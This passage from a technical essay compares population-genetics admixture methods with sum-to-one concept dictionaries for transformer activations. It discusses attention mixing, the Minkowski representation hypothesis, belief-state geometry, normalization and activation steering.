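The same mistake has affected research on real people. The Ari of Ethiopia include two occupational groups, Blacksmiths and Cultivators. In ADMIXTURE plots, the Blacksmiths appeared to descend entirely from one ancestral population and the Cultivators from a mixture. Two teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. A third team, led by van Dorp, found that they had a common origin. It attributed the Blacksmiths' 100 percent share to a bottleneck that made them genetically distinctive after they became isolated, probably because they were marginalized.

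### How the sample determines the components

Which populations appear pure also depends on who is in the sample. With K = 2, Native Americans appeared unmixed in one study of people from around the world, while people from Papua New Guinea appeared unmixed in another study that included many more Melanesians. In an analysis of mostly Melanesian samples, the French appeared as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians for every K from 2 to 9, and formed their own cluster only at K = 10. Similarly, a dictionary could give several atoms to a topic that is common in its training data and represent a rare topic as a mixture of others.

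Ancestry that everyone in a sample shares doesn't appear in the plot. People outside Africa have a few percent Neanderthal ancestry, but if it hardly varies between individuals, the programs don't detect it and instead include it in the ancestral populations. Similarly, a concept equally present in every activation can become part of all the atoms of a sum-to-one dictionary and never appear in the codes.

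### Testing the mixture with badMIXTURE

Lawson and colleagues developed badMIXTURE to test whether a mixture plausibly explains the data. It uses a second description of each genome, called a palette. For each stretch of a person's genome, the program CHROMOPAINTER finds the most closely related person in the sample. A person's palette gives the proportion of their genome that matches each labelled population.

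If the person really is a recent mixture, the palette should be a mixture of the ancestral populations' palettes, with the same shares that ADMIXTURE found. Let C be the table of observed palettes, with one row per person, and Z the table of ancestry shares. badMIXTURE keeps Z fixed and looks for ancestral palettes Q such that

C ≈ ZQ.

The least-squares solution is Q = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀC, and the differences C − ZQ show where the mixture model fits poorly. The test needs more distinct ancestry profiles than ancestral populations. Otherwise every profile could have its own palette, and the fit would be perfect whether or not the assumed history was right.

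In the simulation of recent admixture, the differences had no systematic pattern. In the other two, the members of P2 matched each other much more than the mixture predicted. Under recent admixture, two members of P2 have the same source for a given stretch of genome with a probability of only

0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395.

All of P1's ancestry comes from a single source, so a member of P1 and a member of P2 have the same source with probability 0.5. People in a recently mixed population therefore aren't especially closely related to each other. If the members of a population are especially closely related, the population probably has a longer history of its own.

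The test is better at rejecting a mixture than at finding the true history. The ghost and bottleneck simulations produced similar differences. Lawson and colleagues recommend following up with methods that test specific hypotheses. With few genetic markers, the data may contain too little signal to distinguish the histories.

Some of a model's components can be right even when its overall fit is poor. An earlier study had described the population of mainland India as a mixture of four ancestral components. The overall fit was poor when tested with badMIXTURE, but most of the mismatch came from recent changes within individual groups. After correcting for these, Lawson and colleagues still found evidence for four components, though the shares were less reliable. In the ADMIXTURE results, the Paniya were the only pure representatives of the Ancestral South Indian component. After the correction,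 two other groups matched the groups associated with that component more closely than the Paniya did.

For a concept dictionary, the second description could be the activations of the same tokens in a later layer. Researchers would keep the shares fixed, fit one later-layer vector for each atom, and check whether the errors form a pattern within any group of inputs. Suppose the codes describe recipes in French as half "French" and half "cooking". If the recipes' later activations all differ in the same direction from an equal mixture of the two atoms' fitted vectors, the network may have a separate concept that the dictionary lacks. With thousands of atoms, the test would need even more distinct mixtures, so it is more practical for a few atoms at a time. Unlike palettes, later activations may not mix linearly even when the earlier ones do, so researchers should first try the test on inputs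 whose mixture they know.

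## Whether model activations are mixtures

Transformers such as GPT-2 and DINOv2 compute some numbers that sum to one by construction, including the attention weights in each layer and a language model's probabilities for the next token. These numbers are not shares of concepts. A sum-to-one dictionary would describe the network itself only if calculations like these produced activations that are mixtures of a fixed set of concepts.

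### Attention as mixing

An attention head mixes the value vectors of all the tokens it can read. Each value vector is a linear function of a token's activation, and the weights α_j come from softmax:

y = Σ α_j v_j, with α_j > 0 and Σ α_j = 1.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. The linear map that follows moves the corners of this hull but doesn't change the weights.

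However, the corners are the value vectors of the current image or text, so they change with each input. A weight of 0.6 is one token's share of the head's attention, not a concept's share of the activation. The output is a mixture of fixed concepts only if the value vectors are also mixtures of those concepts. Suppose one token's value vector is half rabbit and half dog, and another's is all rabbit. If the head gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its output is 80 percent rabbit and 20 percent dog.

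Each layer has several attention heads, and their outputs add up. The Minkowski sum of several sets contains every sum of one point from each set. If one head's outputs lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and another's lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4), the Minkowski sum is a square. At its corner (4, 4), the first head puts all its weight on (4, 0) and the second puts all its weight on (0, 4). Each head's weights sum to one, so the weights of both heads sum to two.

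Fel and colleagues prove that the combined output of the heads always lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls, and that the outputs fill the whole sum if every head can produce any list of weights. The version of DINOv2 they study doesn't satisfy this condition because its heads compare 261 tokens using queries of 64 numbers. The scores can therefore vary in at most 64 independent directions, while arbitrary weights would require 260.

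Attention is also only part of a layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write a layer as two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(x) and x_next = x′ + MLP(x′).

An activation is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs so far. The proof covers only the attention terms. An MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and its output need not be a mixture.

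### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose that whole activations nevertheless have this form. Their Minkowski representation hypothesis divides the archetypes into groups T_1, T_2 and so on, which they call tiles. Every activation is then a sum of mixtures, one from each active group:

x = Σ_{g∈S} Σ_{i∈T_g} z_i d_i, with z_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈T_g} z_i = 1 for each g in S.

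S is the set of active groups, which is small compared with the total number of groups.

The shares within each active group sum to one. A patch of brown fur can have a share of one for "rabbit" among the animals and a share of one for "brown" among the colours, while a single sum-to-one constraint across all groups would divide the weight between them. If the share of brown falls to 0.6, the remaining 0.4 goes to other colours and the share of rabbit doesn't change. The sum-to-one constraint therefore forces negative correlations only within a group. The entries of the whole code add up to the number of active groups.

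A group may also include an archetype at zero, which works as a slack atom. A group with only two archetypes, 0 and d, can contribute d scaled by any factor from zero to one. The hypothesis therefore includes ordinary amounts, provided they have an upper limit, so it is difficult to refute unless the groups are specified.

Under this hypothesis, as in SpaDE, a concept is a location instead of a direction. An activation of (8, 0) contains twice as much of the direction (1, 0) as an activation of (4, 0). But if the concept is the archetype at (4, 0), the activation at (4, 0) matches it exactly and the one at (8, 0) is 4 units away. Fel and colleagues describe concepts as landmarks of this kind, or as the regions between a few of them. They draw on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which concepts are convex regions, so anything between two members of a category also belongs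 to it.

Fel and colleagues present three kinds of evidence from the last layer of DINOv2. One is that straight lines between pairs of activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. They consider this consistent with a Minkowski sum. But a Minkowski sum of convex hulls is itself convex, so it contains every straight line between its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if real activations occupy a small part of the sum, for example because few groups are active at once. The paths through neighbours would stay close to the data under any hypothesis, since they go from one data point to the next.

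Fel and colleagues also applied classical archetypal analysis, which corresponds to a single group. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the activations as well as their SAE did, despite its strict constraints. However, it chose new archetypes for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten points also lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine components would fit at least as well, without any sum-to-one constraint. The result is good evidence that the activations within an image vary in few directions. Showing that they also fill a hull with ten corners would require archetypal analysis to come close to the error of the nine-component fit.

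The remaining evidence is that the archetypes tend to be active together in clusters, as they would if they belonged to groups. Such clusters could also appear because an image contains a few distinct regions, such as an animal and its background.

Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because other geometries could produce the same patterns. They tested one model and treat the hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one.

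### Recovering the groups

Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of a single layer don't determine the groups. Fel and colleagues prove this with the support function of a set, h(u), which is the largest inner product between u and any point in the set. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions of its parts. Recovering the parts therefore means splitting one support function into a sum of several, which can usually be done in infinitely many ways.

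Their example is a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. The horizontal segment is itself the sum of two shorter ones, whose lengths can be in any proportion, so the same rectangle can come from two groups or from three.

A regular hexagon is harder to interpret because it is both the sum of three segments and the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. The same activations could therefore come from three groups of two concepts or from two groups of three.

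The shares can be ambiguous even when the groups are known. Suppose one triangle has the corners a, b and c, and the other has the corners −a, −b and −c. Adding a point from each triangle gives a point in a hexagon centred at zero. Zero is the sum of p and −p for any point p in the first triangle, so the share of concept a at the centre could be anything from zero to one.

The proof uses only the shape of the region that the activations fill. If the groups vary independently, how often activations fall in different parts of the region may provide more information. Fel and colleagues suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers. A researcher can read each head's weights and value vectors directly, so it is clear how an attention output divides into heads, but the researcher still has to find out which concepts each value vector contains.

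### Shares as probabilities

Some shares have a clearer interpretation because they are probabilities. Suppose a text switches between prose and code, and the mode stays the same from one token to the next with probability 0.9. An equals sign has probability 0.2 in prose and 0.8 in code. If a reader at first considers both modes equally likely and then sees an equals sign, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.2 for prose and 0.8 for code. Because the mode may switch, the probabilities for the next token are 0.26 for prose and 0.74 for code.

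This is a small hidden Markov model, a process whose tokens depend on a hidden state that changes at random. The list of probabilities for the hidden states is the belief state, b. Let T_ij(x) be the probability that a process in state i produces token x and moves to state j. Then the belief after seeing x is

b′_j = Σ_i b_i T_ij(x) / Σ_i Σ_k b_i T_ik(x).

The entries of a belief must sum to one because the process is always in exactly one state. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle. A share of 0.74 for code means that the text is probably in code mode, not that 74 percent of the text is code.

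*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a transformer trained to predict tokens from such a process represents these beliefs in its activations. For a three-state process called Mess3, theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal pattern in the triangle, and a two-dimensional linear projection of the activations closely resembled it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) reports that in a one-layer transformer, the activations closely match the predicted pattern after the MLP but form a different one directly after attention, so attention's mixing alone doesn't produce the beliefs.

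In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, so that every token encoded one output from each. A joint representation has one entry for every combination of states, or 3⁵ = 243 entries. Because these sum to one, it needs 242 dimensions. A factored representation treats each process separately and needs only two dimensions for each, or ten in total.

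After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance in the activations, while a joint representation would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. Larger transformers with enough room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn one fixed total per group, the structure that Fel and colleagues propose for DINOv2. But the beliefs for only three of the five processes lie in a triangle. The other two processes are generalized models whose predictive states form a disc, so some parts of the activation aren't shares.

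A factored representation can't store correlations between processes. Suppose two processes are either both in state A or both in state B, with equal probability. The separate beliefs are each 50/50, which doesn't rule out one process being in A and the other in B. Shai and colleagues created such correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first, and when there was a lot of noise, they used more later in training. Transformers therefore seem biased toward representing each process separately, even when this makes their predictions worse.

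*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to agents that respond to each other. Linear regression on the activations predicted the beliefs about each agent with an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of at least 0.992 on unseen data.

### Beliefs in language models

These small transformers learned only from the hidden processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models on 40 hidden Markov models. They wrote each process's output as a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F", and put it in the prompt. They then fitted linear regressions from the activations to the correct beliefs, using only the last 5,000 positions. In the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99.

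In control tests, when Balcells and colleagues shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones, R² was extremely low. They also gave the models sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before. R² was still surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a model tracks a longer history. But sequences from the full processes usually scored higher, and the size of the difference correlated with the theoretical prediction (r between 0.59 and 0.86).

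Another possibility is that the activations contain only the probabilities of the next token. These are a linear function of the beliefs:

p = bM,

where M lists each token's probability in each hidden state. For Mess3, M is invertible, so a linear regression can't distinguish beliefs from token probabilities. Two other families, Wing and Strata, can distinguish them, because several beliefs give the same token probabilities. There, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct token probabilities did. The activations must therefore contain more than the next prediction, although Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that it could be some other feature from which beliefs can be calculated. They also chose processes with low randomness and distinctive geometry, so the result may not hold for hidden Markov models in general.

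Ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare with the activations, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with the language model Gemma-2-2B, steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The hidden state was the choice of direction, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. An ideal observer who knows the steered model's token probabilities can calculate the exact belief about the hidden state at every token.

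Jerpelea trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on these documents. A regression on its activations predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state that the regression rated most probable was correct 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. A transformer trained on unsteered text had a low R², but one trained on text in which the state could jump to any other, not just a neighbour, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from recognizing the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 may come from having learned the ring.

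The experiment also separates beliefs from the arrangement of the concepts. Shares show how close an activation is to each corner, but not which corners are similar. To compare the corners, Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state. At first the averages formed a clear ring, but this could have been a trace of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, which have no previous state, the ring disappeared from the two main components.

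A weaker ring remained in other directions. The best circle in the true order explained 38 percent of the variance between the averages, more than the best circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The mean over all orders must be 2/7, or about 29 percent, because a circle uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight centred points can vary. This is convincing evidence for the order, but the ring accounts for only a modest part of the differences between the states.

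In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead looked for simplices that a model had learned from ordinary text. He grouped the atoms of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B by direction and fitted a simplex to each group's contribution, using a neural version of archetypal analysis. This gave 13 candidates, most of them triangles. In one, the corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person.

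A group of SAE atoms can look like a simplex just because different atoms respond to different contexts. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether the shares predicted the probabilities of 50 tokens better than the best single SAE entry. The shares did better for five of the 13 candidates, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three random groups. One random group passed according to one table caption, but none did according to the p-values in the table. In the clearest case, R² near the corners was 0.61 for the shares and 0.54 for the best entry.

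This test isn't as decisive as Levinson suggests. The shares in a triangle are two independent numbers calculated from up to 26 SAE entries, so they can combine information that no single entry has, even if the group isn't a mixture. A fairer comparison would use the best pair of entries. Three random groups are also too few. If five of the 16 groups passed for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, the three random groups would all fail 29 percent of the time.

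Levinson checked the method on a small transformer trained on five known processes. The method found all five, with R² between 0.31 and 0.89 and an average of 0.61. It can therefore detect belief states but recovers their shares only roughly. Levinson considers the Gemma results preliminary because no labelled data exist for hidden variables such as grammatical person in ordinary text.

### Amounts and curves

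Other evidence suggests that networks use amounts. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families of language models, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the correction depends on how much the earlier layer added. This finding concerns whole contributions rather than single concepts, but a code of shares would describe it poorly because such a code can represent the removal of one concept only as an increase in others.

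The cancellation also matters for any dictionary trained on a single layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add features, some of which the next layer cancels. A concept could then have a large share in one layer but little influence on the output.

Some observations fit either interpretation. The DINOv2 dictionary contains pairs of atoms that point in almost opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Fel and colleagues interpret each pair as a single axis with a sign. A grey shirt would be near zero on that axis, but it could equally be a 50/50 mixture in a group with two archetypes. A quantity without an upper limit would be easier to interpret, because a line that never ends can't be the convex hull of a finite set of archetypes. Bhalla and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent open-ended numbers along a line.

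Curved concepts fit neither interpretation well. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents age, temperature and colour as curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually between two values changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model uses this geometry.

The days of the week show what a sum-to-one code does with a curve. Suppose they are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with an atom for each day. An equal mixture of Wednesday and Thursday lies 0.90 from the centre, close to the circle. An equal mixture of Wednesday and Sunday lies only 0.22 from the centre. If the circle represents the day itself, this mixture doesn't correspond to any day. If the shares are probabilities, it could mean that the model gives the two days equal probability.

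Bhalla and colleagues describe different ways SAEs can represent such a curve. In capture, a small fixed set of atoms spans the whole curve, while in tiling each atom responds to one section of it. Too many active atoms cause dilution, where redundant atoms respond to overlapping sections. On artificial data with known curves and surfaces, capture was best when the SAE used about four atoms at a time. The SAEs they trained on language models mixed capture and tiling.

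When an ordinary SAE tiles a curve, each entry behaves somewhat like a share, even though nothing forces the entries to sum to one. As an activation moves along the temperature curve, the entry for "warm" falls while the entry for "hot" rises. The fall doesn't mean that the activation contains less information about temperature, so it would be a mistake to read the entry as an amount of "temperature".

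Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of points from several shapes, one for each active concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the case where every shape is a ray, so each concept has an amount. The Minkowski hypothesis is the case where every shape is a convex hull, so each group has shares. The shapes could also be curves, and a network could combine all three. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) provides some evidence for groups in vision models. Dictionaries made of blocks of atoms described activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. But two dimensions could equally contain a triangle of shares, a circle, or the amounts of two things.

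### Layer normalization

Even when a network stores amounts, its layers may respond only to their ratios. In most transformers, attention and the MLP don't read the activation directly. They read a normalized copy of fixed length. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm, a common method, as moving the activation straight towards or away from zero until it reaches a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions:

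RMSNorm(x) = √d x / ‖x‖.

LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the activation's coordinates. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this removes the part of the activation along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then rescales the rest to length √d. Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm usually multiply each coordinate by a learned constant afterwards. With either method, doubling the activation doesn't change the layer's normalized input.

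Suppose each concept's atom has length one and is perpendicular to the others, and an activation contains amounts 3 and 4 of two concepts. Its length is 5, so RMSNorm turns the amounts into 0.6 and 0.8, ignoring a factor of √d. If the activation also contains an amount 12 of a third concept, its length is 13, and the first two amounts become 0.23 and 0.31. Their ratio is still 3:4, but the third concept has made both smaller, as it would in a sum-to-one code.

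A single very large coordinate can have the same effect. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) explains that such a coordinate increases the length that normalization divides by, which shrinks all the others. If its magnitude is three times the length of the rest of the activation, RMSNorm reduces the rest to 1/√10, or about 32 percent, of what it would otherwise be.

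Normalization doesn't turn amounts into shares, because it fixes the sum of squares rather than the sum. Two equal concepts become 0.71 each, not 0.5. Normalization can also change existing shares. For example, an equal mixture of the atoms (4, 0) and (0, 1) is the activation (2, 0.5). Normalization makes the atoms equal in length but leaves the activation four times as large in the first direction as in the second, so its shares become 80 and 20 percent. Fel and colleagues note that linear maps preserve shares but that LayerNorm and RMSNorm aren't linear. They add that many normalization methods become linear after training, when their averages are fixed. This is true of batch normalization, but LayerNorm and RMSNorm still calculate a new scale for every token.

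The model keeps the original length, because each layer reads a normalized copy of the activation and adds its output to the unnormalized one. If two activations differ only in length, the layer reads the same normalized copy and adds the same vector to both. A vector of length 5 at right angles to the activations would turn one of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 14 degrees. The total amount therefore affects how easily later layers can change an activation's direction.

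Some neurons appear to control a model's confidence by changing the activation's length. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that about a dozen of GPT-2's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the scores for the next token. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these dimensions. Their output makes the activation longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks the rest of it. If this reduces the gap between the top two tokens' scores from 2 to 1, the odds between them fall from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1, but their order stays the same. This resembles adding weight to a slack atom, which lowers the other atoms' shares without changing their ratios to each other.

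The effect depends on the normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studies versions of GPT-2 further trained to work without LayerNorm. The same neurons remain, but they can no longer control confidence by changing the activation's length. In these models, doubling the final activation doubles the differences between the tokens' scores, so absolute amounts affect the output directly.

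## Steering a concept that is a share

Steering changes an activation while the model runs, for example to make a language model's answers more formal. A researcher can increase one entry of a code made of amounts without changing the others. But if the entries must sum to one, increasing one concept takes weight from others, so the researcher also has to specify which concepts lose weight and by how much.

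### Which concepts give up weight

Suppose we want to raise the third share in the code (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to 0.5. The other two must then lose 0.3 in total. Suppose also that some behaviour of the model depends on the score 4z_2 + 2z_3, which starts at 1.6. The first concept has no effect on this score, and the second has the largest.

| Where the weight comes from | New code | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
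| The first concept | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | +0.6 |
| Both, in proportion to their shares | (0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5) | +0.15 |
| Both, in equal parts | (0.35, 0.15, 0.5) | 0 |
| The second concept | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | −0.6 |

The third share is 0.5 in every row, but the score can rise, stay the same or fall. The activations also differ, for example by 0.1125(d_1 − d_2) between the first two rows.

Kim and Wang (2026), in *Kernel-Based Functional Balancing for Causal Inference with Compositional Treatments*, give formulas for such changes. They study treatments that divide up a fixed resource, such as a budget or the hours of a day, and approximate the outcome by a linear score with a coefficient β_i for each part. Moving an amount δ from part j to part i changes the score by

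δ(β_i − β_j).

If all the other parts shrink by equal amounts, their average coefficient replaces β_j. If they shrink in proportion to their shares, the average is weighted by those shares. Only differences between coefficients matter, so the effect of raising a concept is always relative to what it replaces.

Subtracting equal amounts from all the other concepts rarely works for a sparse code. In a dictionary of 32,000 atoms with eight active, almost all the other atoms already have zero weight. Even among the active atoms, a share may be smaller than the amount to be subtracted from it. The proportional rule avoids both problems because it multiplies every other share by the same positive number.

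### Moving towards an atom and adding it

The proportional rule has a simple geometric form. Moving an activation in a straight line towards the atom d_3 gives

(1 − t)x + t d_3,

where t runs from zero to one. This multiplies every share by 1 − t and then adds t to the third. To raise a share from z to a target z′, we need t = (z′ − z)/(1 − z), which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 in the example. The first two shares become 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125 and 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.1875. Studies of how people spend their time use the same factor. When one activity gains time, *Recommended 24-h movement behavior patterns and equivalent impacts on mental health* reduces the others by the extra minutes divided by the minutes they originally took up.

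The more common method of steering adds a multiple of the atom, x + αd_3, and subtracts nothing. The weights then sum to 1 + α. With α = 0.3, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The resulting point can lie outside the convex hull. If the only atoms are (4, 0) and (0, 4), adding half of the first atom to (2, 2) gives (4, 2), which is not on the segment between them. The closest mixture is (3, 1), with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A sum-to-one encoder that finds the best fit would therefore halve the second concept's share, from 0.5 to 0.25, although the steering didn't change its weight. With a slack atom, the added weight can come from the slack until none is left.

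The two methods are more alike than they seem, because

(1 − t)x + t d = (1 − t) [x + (t/(1 − t)) d].

Moving towards the atom with t = 0.375 therefore gives an activation with the same direction as adding the atom with α = 0.6, but the lengths differ by a factor of 1.6. RMSNorm or LayerNorm removes this difference, so the next layer receives the same input in both cases, and the lengths matter only when the layer adds its output to the activation. An experiment that compares the two methods at the same numerical strength, say t = α = 0.5, mostly compares different directions.

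Many steering vectors already specify which concept loses weight. A common method takes the average activation of examples with the concept and subtracts the average of examples without it. If these two averages are the atoms d_i and d_j, adding α(d_i − d_j) moves α from concept j to concept i, and the weights still sum to one. Assuming the original activation has a unique code, the steered activation leaves the hull only if α is larger than the share of concept j.

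*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes two usual choices for the examples without the concept, which can be random or express the opposite concept. For a sum-to-one code, this choice determines what the new concept replaces. With random examples, steering takes weight from an average mixture of concepts, which the activation being steered may not contain, while with opposite examples it takes weight only from the opposite concept.

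### Total and relative effects

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether eating more fat causes weight gain. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* (Arnold, Berrie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two effects. The total effect is what happens when someone adds fat to their diet and changes nothing else, so they also consume more energy. The relative effect is what happens when fat replaces protein and carbohydrate while energy intake stays the same. Both questions make sense, but the answers can be very different.

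If the total can't change, only the relative effect exists. A day always has 24 hours, so spending more time sitting means spending less time on something else. Arnold and colleagues conclude that no analysis can separate the effect of more sitting from that of less activity. Similarly, suppose a language model becomes more polite when a researcher raises the share of "formal" at the expense of "humorous". The result doesn't show whether the added formality or the loss of humour was responsible. If the network stores amounts rather than shares, the researcher can test each change separately.

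Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, require every change to a composition to specify what happens to all its parts. They also show that changing an underlying amount doesn't always have a well-defined effect on the shares. For example, the amounts 5, 3 and 2 give the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and so do the amounts 50, 30 and 20. Adding 3 units to the third part raises its share to 0.38 in the first case but only to 0.22 in the second. Doubling the third part raises its share to one third in both cases. We can therefore steer a concept by multiplying its amount even if the total is unknown, but multiplication can't introduce a concept whose share is zero.

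Interventions on a summary of the code are even more ambiguous. *A Causal View on Compositional Data* (Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus, 2021) discusses claims that the diversity of gut microbes affects health. Most measures of diversity don't depend on which microbe has which share, so an instruction to raise diversity doesn't specify which microbes should increase. In data from an experiment with 57 newborn mice, the estimated effect of diversity on body weight had opposite signs for Shannon and Simpson diversity. An instruction to make an activation "purer" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify which concept should dominate.

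### Saturation and overshoot

Under Fel and colleagues' Minkowski representation hypothesis, activations are sums of mixtures. If a concept is an archetype, steering towards it should have a maximum, because the concept is fully present once the activation reaches the archetype. Steering along a direction should first bring the activation closer to the archetype, then carry it past, away from realistic activations. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why the benefits of SAE steering level off or reverse at high strengths. They illustrate the prediction with a diagram but don't test it.

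The prediction depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose the activation is (0, 4) and the archetype is (4, 0), so they are 5.7 apart and at right angles. Adding the archetype once gives (4, 4), at a distance of 4 and an angle of 45 degrees. Adding it three times gives (12, 4), which overshoots to a distance of 8.9 even though the angle keeps shrinking, to 18 degrees. Moving the original activation three quarters of the way to the archetype gives (3, 1), which has the same angle but is only 1.4 away. In a model that normalizes its activations, an overshoot in distance alone may have little effect on behaviour.

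A steering vector made from the difference of two averages can overshoot in direction too. For example, adding twice the difference between (4, 0) and (0, 4) to the activation (0, 4) gives (8, −4), which is past the archetype (4, 0) and points 27 degrees away from it.

A rise and fall in the output is not evidence of an archetype either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer in which each token's score is a linear function of the activation, so steering changes every score at a constant rate, without limit, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They prove that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as steering gets stronger. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than other tokens, and the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

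Three tokens are enough to show why. Suppose the scores of "furious", "annoyed" and "calm" start at 0, 0 and 3, and one unit of steering adds 2, 1 and 0 to them:

| Steering strength | "furious" | "annoyed" | "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The probability of "annoyed" rises at first because its score grows faster than the probability-weighted average score. It falls once "furious" dominates that average. The probability of "furious" levels off because it can't exceed 100 percent. The peak and the leveling off occur because the output probabilities are themselves shares, even though the amount of anger in the activation increases steadily throughout.

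Plateaus could also come from how later layers process the activation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that English, Chinese and Greek activations occupy separate basins, and links these basins to error correction. Adding the difference between the average Chinese and English activations often made the model continue an English text with a Chinese character. If later layers correct small displacements, steering will have little effect until it pushes the activation into another basin, and little further effect after that. This would produce plateaus whether or not the basins' centres are archetypes.

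### Experiments with centroids

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) tested steering Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B towards a location in activation space. The researchers divided the space into as many as 32,000 regions and moved activations in a straight line towards a region's centroid. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE features, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and for expressing the intended concept.

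This is good evidence that centroids are useful targets, but it doesn't show that concepts are shares. The centroids and the SAE features are different vectors found by different methods, so the advantage may come from the vectors rather than from how the researchers applied them. A fairer comparison would apply each vector both ways, with strengths that give the same direction.

Moving the whole activation towards a centroid also weakens everything else in the activation. At t = 1, the centroid replaces the activation, and only other tokens or later layers can restore the lost information. If concepts form groups whose weights each sum to one, a better method would move weight only within a group. For a patch that shows a brown dog, adding a multiple of d_rabbit − d_dog shifts weight from "dog" to "rabbit" without changing the weight of "brown".

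Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B between the centroids of related values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's answers changed smoothly, which fits shares because the weight moves gradually from one centroid to the other. The result fits amounts equally well, since a gradual change in the activation should produce a gradual change in the output. The two accounts differ more if steering continues past the second centroid, where the first centroid's weight would become negative.

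Bhalla and colleagues also offer an explanation for why steering with a single SAE feature often works badly. If several features each cover a section of a curve, increasing only one pushes the activation off the curve. To move from warm to hot, a researcher would have to lower the "warm" feature and raise the "hot" one, so steering with an ordinary SAE can also require reallocation among its entries.

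In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted numbers from a normal distribution, and the researchers steered it along a straight line from a distribution centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. When the prediction's centre reached 500, its spread was unexpectedly much larger than that of either original distribution. They attribute this to the straight line leaving the curved arrangement of the activations.

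If the weights are probabilities, the steered model may instead have split its probability between values around 300 and values around 700, not concentrated it around 500. An equal mixture of the two distributions also has its centre at 500, and its standard deviation is at least 200 because each original centre is 200 away. The shape of the prediction could help distinguish these explanations, since a mixture should have two peaks.

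### Patching beliefs

The strongest evidence that a network uses shares comes from small transformers trained on known processes. Ehrlich and colleagues took the part of an activation that represents the belief about one of two interacting agents and replaced it with the corresponding part from another token sequence. This closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original predictions and those an ideal observer would make from the substituted belief. The same method did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

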